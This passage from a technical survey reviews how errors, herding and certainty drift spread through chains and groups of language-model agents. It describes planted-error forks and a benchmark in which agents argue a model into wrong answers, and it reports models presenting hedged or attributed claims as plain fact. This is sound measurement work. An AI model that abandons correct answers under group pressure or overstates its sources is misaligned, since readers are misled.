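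The chance of a wrong cascade also depends on how agents break ties. In the 1992 model, an agent with balanced evidence flips a coin, so the second agent sometimes joins the first despite its own test result. With tests that are 70% accurate, this raises the chance of a wrong cascade to about 25%. In many later models, including the one in *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025), the agent follows its own evidence, as it does here.

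Showing agents each other's test results as well as their choices would prevent the problem. As Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, later agents can then use an agent's evidence even when that agent followed the majority, so a long enough run of contrary results will overturn a wrong majority.

A cascade is also easier to overturn than its size suggests. After two matching choices, an ideal agent is 84.5% sure of the answer, and it stays that sure however many others join. In *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025), the accuracy of the evidence varies between agents, and an agent follows its own evidence if that evidence is at least as reliable as the group's current belief. A single test that is right 90% of the time could therefore reverse the cascade, even after a hundred agents had joined it.

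### Measuring the effect of an agent's own evidence

A researcher can test for a cascade directly from its definition by changing an agent's private evidence and checking whether the agent's decision changes.

The researcher first asks each agent for a judgment before it has any contact with the others, once without evidence and once with a private test result of known accuracy. The answer without evidence matters because a model's training may already incline it toward one option. The researcher then keeps the question fixed and varies only what the agent sees of the others: nothing, some choices for the pipes, or some for the plant. For any set of visible choices c, the effect of the agent's own evidence is

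E(c) = P(chooses pipes | own test points to pipes, c) − P(chooses pipes | own test points to plant, c)

The probabilities come from asking fresh copies of the agent many times. An agent that always follows its own test has E = 1, and an agent in a cascade has E = 0.

A value of zero does not prove that the group's agreement is badly founded. An agent that sees nine genuine test results for the pipes should choose the pipes whatever its own test shows. So the researcher also has to check whether the visible choices rest on separate evidence. To do this, the researcher can keep all eleven test results fixed and shuffle the order in which the agents decide. If eight tests point to the pipes and three to the plant, a simultaneous vote always picks the pipes. Agents that decide in turn by the rule above would settle on the plant in one of every 15 orders. With a split of six to five, they would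 do so in one of every three.

| Source of the agreement | Judgments before contact | Whose evidence can change the group's answer | Effect of shuffling the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled evidence | Follow each agent's own evidence | Any agent's, if the split is close | None |
| Cascade | Follow each agent's own evidence | Only that of the first few agents | Can reverse the answer |
| Bias that all the agents share | Agree whatever the evidence | No agent's | None |

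The last row includes false consensus among agents that share a base model. Detecting it requires the agents' judgments from before they communicate, because they already agree by then.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) applied part of this test to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each model received one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, along with the accuracy of each. Clues and advisers were each right 66.7% of the time in a medical task, 70% in an investment task and 55% in a legal task. The researchers estimated how much weight the models gave each source, where an ideal reasoner would give every source a weight of 1. In the medical and investment tasks, the models underweighted all the evidence. In the legal task, they weighted the advisers' decisions above 1.55 and their own clue at 0.81.

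Taken at face value, the legal weights would start a cascade after a single decision. The second agent would tend to follow the first even against its own clue, so the group's answer would rest on one clue and be wrong about 45% of the time, compared with 40% for a cascade under the ideal rule with equally weak clues. However, only the legal task used an accuracy of 55%, so its subject or wording may explain the difference. The researchers also supplied the advisers' decisions in the prompt, so they measured how one agent responds to others, not how a group develops.

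### Herding in parallel populations

In a live group, each agent's choice becomes part of what the next agent sees. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied this feedback by adapting Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

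For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 separate "worlds". One was an independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no earlier recommendations. The other 16 had 720 agents each. In eight weak-influence worlds, agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. In eight strong-influence worlds, they saw the same counts with the most recommended songs listed first. The experiment used 168,480 agents in all.

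Hashemi and colleagues compared the worlds in two ways. *Divergence* measures how far an influence world moved from the model's independent preferences. If p(i) is song i's share of all recommendations in the influence world and q(i) its share in the independent world, then

D = Σ p(i) · log [p(i) / q(i)]

*Unpredictability* is the average difference in a song's share between two influence worlds. A researcher needs both measures because, if visible counts pushed every world toward the same songs, divergence would be high but unpredictability low. High unpredictability means that different songs became popular in different worlds, even though the model, the songs and the procedure were the same.

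Visible counts raised both measures in all 13 models. On average, divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. To see how much early choices mattered, Hashemi and colleagues correlated each song's share among the first 30 agents with its share among all later agents. The table compares this correlation with the one between influence worlds and the independent world, under strong influence.

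| Population | Influence worlds and independent world | First 30 agents and later agents |
|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.149 | 0.986 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.118 | 0.998 |

In the Gemma worlds, the first 30 agents' choices almost completely settled the final ranking, which had little to do with the model's independent preferences. For GPT-5, the final ranking correlated about as strongly with independent preferences as with the early choices, so good songs still mostly won. Most models picked evenly from all positions in a randomly ordered list, so a habit of choosing from the top of the list probably doesn't explain the pattern.

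Human groups tended to recover. In 15 of 16 worlds, choices in the second half matched independent preferences better than choices in the first half did. Among the language models, the average change was close to zero under strong influence, although a longer run might have shown some recovery.

Under strong influence, more capable models diverged less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between benchmark score and divergence. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people in that condition. The newer models of late 2026 may therefore herd less on this task. The human comparison is rough because people listened to different songs and chose how many to sample.

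Part of the herding may have been sensible, because an agent that can read only four of 48 lyrics has little besides titles and popularity to go on. Letting agents pick twelve songs reduced both divergence and unpredictability. The experiment shows that visible counts moved groups away from their independent preferences, but it can't show whether the agents' own evidence had stopped mattering, because songs have no right answer and the agents held no private evidence of known accuracy.

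### Predicting a group from a single agent

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) used measurements of a single agent to predict how a whole network would behave. They told Mistral 7B, a small open model, that m of the k accounts it followed supported a political post, and asked whether it would reshare the post. They ran 200 queries for each combination of m and k to estimate f(m, k), the probability that the model would say yes.

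An agent in their networks decides again whenever more of its contacts share the post. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] · [1 − f(2, k)] · … · [1 − f(m, k)]

For example, if an agent has a 10% chance of sharing at each of three exposures, its chance of sharing at least once is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

Baumann and Starnini put F into standard equations for spreading on networks and compared the predictions with full simulations of 1,000 agents, using four posts and three kinds of network. The predictions closely matched the simulations, including on how many initial sharers a post needed to reach most of the network. As Baumann and Starnini acknowledge, a close match is expected when agents have no memory and see only the post, m, and k.

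The predictions failed when the researchers assumed that only m/k, the fraction of an agent's contacts who had shared the post, mattered. An agent shared the post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had. In networks with a few highly connected agents, considering only the fraction put the predicted reach of a post off by 17 to 38 percentage points on average. An agent tested in a group of five may therefore respond differently to the same fraction in a group of a hundred.

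A post's content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post about gun rights, the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. On a sparse network, the gun rights post spread from 1.6% of the agents to 73%. The averaged response gave a 45% probability of sharing with one contact in three and did not predict this jump.

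In this work, "cascade" means only that sharing spread widely. The agents had no evidence about whether a post was true, and their prompt described a user who tries to maximize engagement. A researcher could extend the method by measuring f(m, k, x), where x is the agent's private evidence, and finding the values of m at which changing x no longer changes the agent's answer. At those values, the agent is in a cascade by the 1992 definition. The measurement would require many queries, since Baumann and Starnini already needed about two million per post for one model and one prompt.

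### Planting an error with a paired fork

Errors can also spread where agents make no decisions and only relay a message. To measure what one error does, a researcher can copy a chain partway along, change one fact in one of the copies and let both continue. The two copies have the same history up to that point, so any consistent difference afterward comes from the changed fact. This design is a *paired fork*, and it gives two measures:

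persistence = (altered chains that still contain the false value) / (all altered chains)

collateral damage = recall of the other facts in the clean chains − recall of the same facts in the altered chains

Zeng used it on the weak Qwen relay, the model that had lost many facts in the recall tests. After the third hop, a program replaced the owner's name, such as "Felix Okafor", with one that appeared nowhere in the brief, such as "Hassan Petrov". The original and altered copies then each ran for three more hops. Zeng tried this on 200 chains, 40 in each format, and 164 of them still contained the owner's name after the third hop.

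The model copied the false name about as reliably as the true one. The false name survived all three hops in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format, while the true name survived in 86% to 100% of the clean copies. Persistence was similar, at 82% to 100%, in the 17 briefs where the replacement worked in every format.

Zeng detected no damage to the other eleven facts, but at 95% confidence the average loss could still be as high as 3 points for triples, 6 for precise prose and 13 for free prose. An error in an owner's name is less likely to spread, because no other fact in these briefs depends on it, but in Singh and Pawar's chains, false numbers spread into calculated figures. A fuller experiment would plant errors both in facts that others depend on and in facts that they don't. It would also include some forks with no planted error, to show how much two copies differ by chance.

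### Why some errors can't be corrected from the message

Suppose two briefs are identical except that the first names Okafor as the owner and the second names Petrov. If someone changes "Okafor" to "Petrov" in the first brief, the two texts become the same. An agent that sees only this text can't tell which brief it came from, and any rule that restored "Okafor" would introduce an error into the second brief. A stronger model or an extra reviewer faces the same limit. The agent needs something that distinguishes the two cases, such as a later line that calls the owner "Felix", or access to the original brief.

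Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, measured how much access to the original problem helps. *Re-derivability*, a term they credit to *Reclaim Evaluation*, is the extent to which an agent can rebuild what it needs from the original problem. They gave 120 math problems to a chain of four agents and planted a false step and a wrong answer in the first agent's output. They then showed the original problem again to none, one, two or all three of the later agents. *Retention* is an arrangement's accuracy with the planted error divided by its accuracy without it.

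| Model | Accuracy without the error, problem hidden | Accuracy without the error, problem shown to all three | Retention, problem hidden | Retention, problem shown to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 86.7% | 0.368 | 0.692 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 80.8% | 0.289 | 0.711 |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% | 82.5% | 0.230 | 0.707 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0% | 38.3% | 0.667 | 0.957 |

Most of the gain came from showing the problem to a single agent, the one that received the planted error directly. Llama's high retention means little, because it solved only a fifth of the problems even without the error, so it had few correct answers to lose. Seeing the problem also helped Qwen3-14B a great deal when there was no error, and the additional benefit when there was one was too small to distinguish from zero. This additional benefit was clear for Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, and for all four models in a shorter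 chain of three agents.

Blanking out the words of the problem removed most of the benefit. With every word blank, Qwen3-14B's accuracy under the error was 22% of its error-free level, compared with 69% with every word visible. The benefit therefore came from the problem's content rather than from the longer prompt.

Bu and colleagues also added an inspector, an agent that looks for mistakes. Without access to the original problem, it didn't correct a single answer on either Qwen model. Giving it access raised accuracy by 61 points for Qwen3-14B and 58 for Qwen3-8B. When there was no error to find, the inspector without access lowered accuracy on the other two models, by 19 points for Phi-4 and 13 for Llama. Giving the inspector the full message history along with the problem didn't raise accuracy further, since the history also contained the planted error.

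### The "Mandela effect" benchmark

The Mandela effect is a false memory that many people share, such as the belief that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, introduced a benchmark for a similar effect in agents in February. It has 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each of 13 models first answered alone, then answered again after other agents had argued for the same plausible wrong answer. The *reality shift rate* considers only the questions that the model got right at first:

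reality shift rate = (questions right alone but wrong after the discussion) / (questions right alone)

When the other agents had no assigned roles, the rate ranged from 15% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 69% for Qwen3-32B. When they had roles, such as an expert and a doubter who eventually gives in, it ranged from 31% for GPT-5 to 99% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Testing each model only on questions it first answered correctly on its own excludes errors caused by ignorance. But a model may also change some answers when it gets the same question twice, so a researcher should measure how often answers change without any discussion.

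Xu and colleagues also had the models summarize the discussion and answer later from the summary. For groups with roles, they report that GPT-5's shift rate fell to 1.67%, which doesn't fit their other figures. GPT-5 was wrong on 17.6% of the questions when it answered alone. If it then lost 1.67% of its correct answers, its error rate would be at most about 19%, but they report 39%. The low shift rate is therefore poor evidence that false beliefs fade.

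A model can also have a low shift rate because it ignores all the other agents. Xu and colleagues trained a Llama model only on examples of resisting false claims. When the other agents argued for the right answer, it still switched to a wrong one on 38.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Training that also included examples of accepting good advice reduced this rate to 1.1%. A test of resistance to false claims should therefore include groups that argue for the right answer.

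The benchmark measures persuasion, which differs from a cascade in two ways. The other agents agreed because they were told to defend the wrong answer, not because they followed one another's choices. They also gave invented supporting details, so a model that changed its mind may have been weighing what looked like evidence.

A falsehood can persist without a cascade. In Zeng's chains, the wrong name survived because each agent copied its input, and the agents had no evidence of their own to ignore. Planted falsehoods, including those behind the false-belief score in Mazumder and colleagues' benchmark, can persist in the same way. A cascade also need not involve a falsehood, since 84.5% of the cascades in the worked example settle on the right answer.

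A researcher can tell a cascade from well-founded agreement by giving later agents in a paired fork private evidence against the planted error. If the agents drop the error when the evidence is strong but not when it is weak, they are still weighing their own evidence. If they keep the error however strong the evidence is, they are ignoring what they know, as agents in a cascade do. In that case, showing them the original brief may not help much, and it would be better to collect each agent's judgment before it sees the others'.

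## Measuring how many different claims survive

A group of agents can settle on the right answer and still lose most of the other explanations it began with. To measure that loss, a researcher collects everything the agents assert and counts the different claims, though the count depends on how the researcher decides whether two claims are different.

### Wording, stances and claims

Suppose four agents discuss whether the town should replace its pipes. Three say yes: one because the pipes are corroded, one because all the affected homes are old, and one because the work will cost more later. The fourth says no, because nobody has tested the treatment plant. That makes two stances and four claims. After the discussion, all four say in their own words that the town should replace the pipes because they are corroded. The wording still varies, but only one stance and one claim remain.

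Wording can become more varied while meaning stays in a narrow range. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, by having three copies of a model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds without a set topic. New words kept appearing, but the second half of each conversation stayed close in meaning to its first ten rounds, at an average cosine distance of 0.192. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length moved 0.14 further from their starting points.

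However, distance from the starting point is a poor measure for a relay, because an agent passing on a brief should stay close to it. Kong and colleagues also measured the range of meanings within each stretch of conversation. This range narrowed over time, but only by 0.02 on a scale that goes up to 1.

### From text to an effective number of claims

In a study revised in 2026, researchers directly counted the claims made by 27 language models. They collected many responses on each topic, split them into atomic claims, grouped the claims that meant the same thing, and computed the diversity of the groups.

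Two claims belong in the same group if each entails the other, as "the pipes are corroded" and "corrosion has damaged the pipes" do. Comparing every pair would take too long, so a program handles the claims one at a time and uses embeddings to find the six most similar earlier claims. A small model trained to judge entailment then checks whether the new claim entails each of the six and whether each of them entails it. The new claim joins the group of its best match, or starts a new group if nothing matches. The study needed about 744 million of these judgments.

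Grouping claims by embedding similarity alone takes less compute but is less accurate. A grader rated the coherence of those groups at 3.48 out of 5, compared with 4.17 for the entailment method.

If pᵢ is the share of all collected claims that fall into group i, the Hill-Shannon diversity is

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally common claims each contribute −0.25 · ln 0.25 ≈ 0.347 to the sum. The total is ln 4 ≈ 1.386, so D = 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is 0.250 + 3 · 0.230 ≈ 0.940, and D ≈ 2.56. A plain count is four in both cases, so it doesn't show that one claim dominates in the second.

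D doesn't depend on which claims the agents make. If they stop mentioning the treatment plant and mention water pressure just as often instead, D stays the same. A researcher should therefore also list the groups that disappeared.

The strict grouping rule can also hide a loss of detail. "14 of the 120 tested homes exceeded the limit" entails "more than a tenth of the tested homes exceeded the limit", but the reverse isn't true, so the two claims form separate groups. If four agents all give the exact count, D is 1. If two of them switch to the vaguer version, D rises to 2, although the agents have learned nothing. Once the other two switch, D returns to 1, even though the exact count is lost. This loss is a realistic concern because GPT-5 rated the facts that survived DelibTrace's discussions as more abstract than those that disappeared (2.73 against 2.33 on a five-point scale).

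The program also misses some matches. About 14% of the similar claims it left out of a group belonged there. Agents that reword heavily may therefore appear more diverse than they are, and a researcher should check this error rate at several hops.

### Diversity within one agent and between agents

A score for the whole group doesn't show which agent holds which claims. If N agents contribute equally and Hᵢ is the entropy of agent i's claims, the pooled diversity splits into two factors:

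D_within = exp[(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N]

D_between = D_pool / D_within

D_between is 1 if all the agents make the same claims in the same proportions, and N if no two agents share a claim. Three groups of four agents can have the same pooled diversity for different reasons:

| Group | D_within | D_between | D_pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent makes one claim that no other agent makes | 1 | 4 | 4 |
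| Two pairs of agents, with two claims per pair | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Every agent makes all four claims | 4 | 1 | 4 |

A deciding agent that reads all four can find four claims in each group. If it reads only one, it finds one claim in the first group, two in the second and four in the third.

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write research proposals, with 50 separate sessions for each of 20 topics. Ideas became more varied as a session progressed, but separate sessions could still produce similar proposals. Diversity measured within one session can therefore increase even when the 50 proposals on a topic vary little.

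Chen and colleagues measured the variety among proposals with the *Vendi Score*, which allows for partial similarity. To compute it, they put the similarities between every pair of n texts in a table, divided the table by n, and took the exponential of the entropy of the resulting table's eigenvalues. If every pair were either identical or completely unrelated, the score would equal the Hill-Shannon diversity. The score agreed with experts on which set was more diverse in 87% of comparisons.

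Adding agents barely raised the score, from about 3.1 for groups of three to 3.3 for groups of seven. The makeup of the group mattered more. Agents playing early-career researchers scored 8.08, while agents playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. The score relies on embeddings, so it suits whole proposals better than single claims.

### Coverage and rarefaction

The number of different claims found rises with the number collected. Messages often get shorter along a chain, so a late hop yields fewer claims and may look less diverse for that reason alone. The usual remedy is *rarefaction*, which means comparing random subsamples of equal size.

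Even with equal sample sizes, a comparison can understate how much two systems differ in diversity. Suppose one system has 10 equally common claims and another has 1,000. A sample of 50 claims from each would contain about 10 different claims from the first system and 49 from the second. The second system is 100 times as diverse but appears only five times as diverse, because the sample includes nearly all of the first system's claims but only about 5% of the second's.

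The ecologists Anne Chao and Lou Jost proposed in 2012 to equalize *coverage* instead. Coverage is the probability that the next claim a system produces will belong to a group already in the sample. If the sample contains n claims, with f₁ groups that appear exactly once and f₂ that appear exactly twice, the estimate is

Ĉ = 1 − (f₁ / n) · [(n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)]

Groups that appear only once matter most, because having many of them in a sample suggests that many other groups remain unseen. With 20 claims, four groups that appear once and two that appear twice, the estimate is 1 − 0.2 · (76 / 80) = 0.81, so the next claim would have about an 81% chance of belonging to a group already in the sample.

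The researcher then thins each sample until all have the same coverage, and compares their diversity at that point. In the example with 10 and 1,000 claims, 50% coverage takes about 7 draws from the first system and 693 from the second. Those draws contain about 5 and 500 different claims, which gives the true ratio of 100.

The method doesn't work on a single message. A summary normally states each claim once, so f₁ equals n, f₂ is zero and the estimated coverage is zero. The researcher has to pool messages from several agents or repeated runs.

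### Twenty-seven models and a search baseline

The 27-model study included models from GPT-3.5, released in late 2022, to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Its 155 topics covered people and events from 12 countries, along with general issues such as nuclear weapons. The researchers phrased a request about each topic in 200 ways. Each model answered each version once from memory and once with retrieved web text in its prompt. The researchers split the resulting 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims. As a baseline, they did the same with up to 40 Google results per topic.

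Diversity rose over the three years in every family of models except Qwen, and GPT-5's was more than five times GPT-4o's. But every system remained below the search baseline. Average Hill-Shannon diversity was 2,621 for GPT-5 and 3,110 for search, which is about 19% higher. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers thinned the other samples to a common coverage but did not adjust the search sample when its coverage was already lower.

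Retrieval increased diversity. In a statistical model of the results, average diversity was about 940 for answers from memory, 1,600 for answers with retrieved text, and 3,110 for search. Average diversity fell with model size, from about 1,130 for small models to 910 for medium ones and 720 for large ones. The researchers suspect that large models memorize more and so repeat the same material, but they didn't test this.

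They also scored the same responses by average cosine similarity. Search was still the most diverse, but the effects of retrieval and model size disappeared, as did most of the improvement over time.

The search baseline compares one model's answers with web pages by many writers, so it estimates what readers would miss by putting many questions to one model instead of reading the web. It doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody checked whether the claims were true. The grouping errors could also make search appear to have more distinct claims than it does, if web writers phrase the same claim in more ways than a model does.

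### Applying the method to agents in exchange

The study samples separate responses, and no model in it read another's output, so it can't show whether exchange between agents reduces diversity. Using the method on a chain or network would require several additions.

The grouping program needs to process the claims from the source and every hop together. Otherwise, group 12 at the first hop may be unrelated to group 12 at the sixth, and the researcher can't tell whether a claim survived or a different one replaced it. With common groups, the researcher can plot diversity from hop 0 onward and mark the last hop at which each claim appeared.

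Experimenters also need to repeat the whole run. Ghafouri and Ferrara's library chains each ended with about nine details. If different runs had kept different details, the pool from 100 runs would contain many details even though each final reader saw only about nine. Reporting diversity both within runs and between them would show this difference.

A researcher also needs a control like DelibTrace's, in which agents rewrite their own texts without seeing anyone else's, to isolate the effect of exchange. Kong and colleagues found a similar leveling-off when a single model kept responding to its own output, so a group can stop exploring for reasons unrelated to its members' influence on each other. The researcher also needs to know what the agents claimed before any contact, since copies of one model may already agree.

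Finally, the researcher must decide how to weight repetition. If one agent makes the same claim ten times, counting every mention lets that agent dominate the result. Counting each claim once per agent avoids this but doesn't reflect how much emphasis the next reader will see.

### Stance entropy in DelibTrace

Besides following facts through a discussion, Wan and colleagues measured whether DelibTrace's agents kept their opposing answers. A grader labeled each post yes or no, and *stance entropy* is

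H = −[p(yes) ln p(yes) + p(no) ln p(no)]

where p(yes) and p(no) are the shares of agents giving each answer. With eight agents, an even split gives 0.693, a split of seven to one gives 0.377, and unanimity gives 0. For GPT-4.1 agents, the entropy fell round by round on both the dilemmas and the news cases, in all three patterns of connection.

Wan and colleagues also report that the agents' stance entropy was much lower than that of real social discussions. The comparison supports the idea that agents converge unusually strongly, but it isn't controlled. Wan and colleagues kept only Reddit dilemmas on which people disagreed, so the high human entropy partly results from that selection. The agents also had to read the other posts and revise their own three times, which people commenting on Reddit don't have to do.

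Across models and patterns of connection, the agents' final majority matched the answer their underlying model gave on its own in 59% to 76% of cases. The majority can still be right, as it was about 81% of the time on dilemmas where people largely agreed and a single model with all the facts judged correctly.

Stance entropy can't detect a loss of reasons, because it is zero when all agents answer yes, whether they give four different reasons or all repeat one. Agents can also preserve their disagreement without preserving more facts, as DelibTrace's stubborn agents did.

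### Does using different models slow the loss?

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, used Hill-Shannon diversity to measure the diversity of models instead of claims. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and trained each copy on its part. The copies then generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided again for the next round of training. Because every copy had equal weight, the diversity of each group of models equaled the number of models in it.

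After each of ten rounds, Hodel and West measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts genuine text better. A single model had the lowest perplexity over the first two or three rounds, but a group of four had the lowest average over all ten. With models nearly three times larger, a group of 16 had the lowest average over ten rounds.

Splitting the text also leaves each model with less to train on, which alone can help once generated text starts to do harm. A further test separated this effect from that of diversity by comparing pairs of models on the same data. Pairing models from different families gave lower perplexity than pairing two identical models. Diversity itself therefore seems to help, at least for these small models from 2019 and 2022.

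The experiment is only indirect evidence about relayed claims, because the models were retrained on each other's text rather than exchanging messages, and perplexity doesn't measure how many claims survive. Results are less encouraging when agents do exchange messages. Kong and colleagues found no reliable gain in the range of meanings when they mixed model families, and DelibTrace's mixed groups kept only slightly more facts than the average for their models scored separately.

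### Invented claims and justified agreement

One objection to all these measures is that a diverse set of claims isn't necessarily a good one. Suppose four agents each make the same four true claims, so that D is 4. If each agent then adds a different false claim, the true claims each have a share of 0.2 and the false ones each have a share of 0.05. D rises to about 6.6, even though a fifth of what the group says is now false.

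Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of change, and only training a model to be diverse significantly increased the differences between conversations. The differences grew because each conversation broke down into its own repetitive, often nonsensical text.

Agreement based on good evidence lowers D. If half the agents blame the pipes and half blame the treatment plant, D is 2. It falls to 1 once a reliable test rules out the plant and every agent accepts the result.

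Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, reply by counting only valid answers. If A is the set of valid answers to a question and A′ is the set of answers a system gives, their measure is the size of the overlap, |A ∩ A′|, so an invented answer adds nothing. They also call this coverage, but it differs from Chao and Jost's coverage. When asked 100 times for a short article about a well-known physicist, Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking every time. Chao and Jost's coverage is high for this sample, because the next article would almost certainly be about Hawking too, but the sample includes only one of the 1,077 names on Wikipedia's list of physicists.

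Kirsten and colleagues asked ten models to name people in six professions and compared the answers with Wikipedia's lists. Together, the models' coverage of the lists ranged from 2% for composers to 24% for women philosophers. These figures are low partly because the prompts asked for someone "well-known", and many of the 4,983 listed composers aren't.

The result also depended on how the researchers asked. Ten separate requests produced an average of 2.9 different valid names, but repeatedly asking for someone else within a conversation produced 8.2. An agent may therefore still be able to supply a claim missing from its ordinary output when asked for alternatives.

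Checking validity made a large difference for weak models. Kirsten and colleagues also asked for new names over 100 rounds, each time listing the names already given. Of the names Qwen 2.5 produced, 71% were invalid, including Aristotle as a woman philosopher. Without the validity check, these mistakes would have raised the count of different names.

The study also asked for proofs of nine mathematical statements and counted the different methods. It instructed the grader to identify each proof's approach and ignore whether the proof was correct, so the count could include methods from invalid proofs.

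In a chain, the source can serve as the list of valid claims. For claims that the agents add, a researcher can use labels from a reference corpus. The researcher can then compute diversity twice, once for only the supported claims and once with the claims the corpus does not cover included. The difference indicates how much of the measured diversity comes from unverified claims.

To allow for justified agreement, the researcher has to update the list of explanations as evidence arrives. Once the test has cleared the treatment plant, the researcher should remove that explanation from the list and not count it as a loss when agents drop it. If agents dropped it before the result came in, the researcher should still count it as a loss.

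Many questions have no such list. Kirsten and colleagues had a model label 500 real questions people had asked ChatGPT. The model labeled 75% as having more than one valid answer and 89 as having infinitely many. For a question such as why people lie, they suggest having people or models sort the answers into themes or lines of reasoning, but the score then depends on who chose the themes. Even in mathematics, a list can be badly incomplete. Wikipedia has 12 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, while the literature contains at least 200.

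There is also no complete list of valid reasons for or against replacing a town's pipes. A researcher can partly address this by recording who holds each view. The brief includes the fifth reviewer's suspicion that the treatment plant is at fault, so a grader can check whether that disagreement survives even if nobody knows whether the suspicion is correct. But if an agent raises an objection that none of the reviewers thought of and the other agents drop it, someone still has to judge whether it should have survived.

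## Measuring drift in certainty, attribution and framing

A claim's meaning can change along a chain of agents even if its names and numbers stay the same. If an agent turns "may cause" into "causes", or drops "critics say", the share of surviving facts might stay at 100%, but readers would get a firmer claim than the source made, or one no longer attributed to anyone.

### Scoring what goes with a fact

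A researcher can catch these changes by splitting each planted fact into a core claim and up to three attachments: a qualifier that limits its certainty, the speaker who made it, and the conditions under which it holds. The grader scores each part separately. The table applies this method to the water brief, whose third relay read, "About 10% of the town's homes have too much lead because of corroded pipes. Reviewers recommend replacing them."

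| Core claim | Qualifier | Speaker | Condition | Third relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead exceeded the limit in 14 of 120 homes | None | None | Tested homes, all built before 1970 | Number rounded, condition lost |
| Corroded pipes are the cause | "may be" | None | None | Claim kept, qualifier lost |
| The town should replace the pipes | None | Four of five reviewers | None | Claim kept, speaker now just "reviewers" |
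| The treatment plant is the cause | "suspects" | The fifth reviewer | None | Claim lost |

Two core claims survive in full, but neither keeps its attachment intact.

Qualifier retention should cover only the facts that survive the relay. Suppose ten facts in a source have qualifiers. After the relay, three still have them, three have become plain statements and four are gone. Qualifier retention is then 3/6, or 50%. Dividing by all ten would give 30%, which mixes lost facts with facts that lost only their qualifiers.

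Measurements also have to keep each hedge paired with its claim. Ghafouri and Ferrara inferred from the rapid loss of hedges in the library chains that tentative claims were turning into plain assertions. But claims disappeared just as fast, and Ghafouri and Ferrara counted hedges and claims separately, so their counts can't show how often a claim survived without its hedge.

Omitting who made a claim does the most harm when sources disagree. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives an example based on several articles about a drug recall. In one, the company said that an impurity came from an outside supplier. In another, investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration traced the contamination to the company's own plant. A model's summary mentioned only "an impurity linked to a third-party solvent supplier", leaving out both "the company said" and the investigators' account, so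 a disputed explanation looked like an accepted one. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found similar changes when models answered questions about documents. A model presented a source's concerns, quoted in a news article, as its own assertions.

### Comparing certainty in pairs

Certainty is hard to score one text at a time. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (June 2026) altered scientific findings to sound more or less certain and tested several scoring methods on them. One trained classifier gave a sentence 0.997 with "suggested" and 0.999 with "strongly support". The scores barely differed because the first was already close to the maximum.

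Showing a grader both texts together worked better. GPT-5.4 mini, which had to reason before answering, recognized 99 of 100 weakened findings and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. It also reported a difference in 13 of 100 pairs that the researchers had meant to be equally certain, though people disagreed about many of those pairs too. Measured rates near 13% may therefore reflect the grader more than the model under test.

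The main experiments used 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them with uncertain wording. Five models rewrote each sentence: GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5.4 mini compared every rewrite with its source in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory answers as ties.

| Task | Rewrites with changed certainty, lowest to highest model |
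|---|---|
| Paraphrasing a scientific finding | 37.5% to 64.0% |
| Rewriting a finding for a newspaper | 44.3% to 75.3% |
| Paraphrasing a radiology sentence | 24.3% to 38.3% |
| Simplifying a radiology sentence for a patient | 12.5% to 26.8% |

Many of these changes were slight. Counting only clear changes lowered the newspaper rates to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but Llama lowered it more often in radiology. Larger models had the problem too. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the findings it rewrote for a newspaper.

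Shortening explains only part of the rise in certainty. Several models raised certainty in about half of their newspaper rewrites even when the length changed by no more than one word. Setting the temperature to zero increased the distortion of certainty, although it had helped to preserve facts in Mohamed and colleagues' translation chains. An instruction to preserve certainty made rises and falls about equally common, but certainty still changed in roughly 40% of the rewrites.

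### Why the first rewrite seemed to matter most

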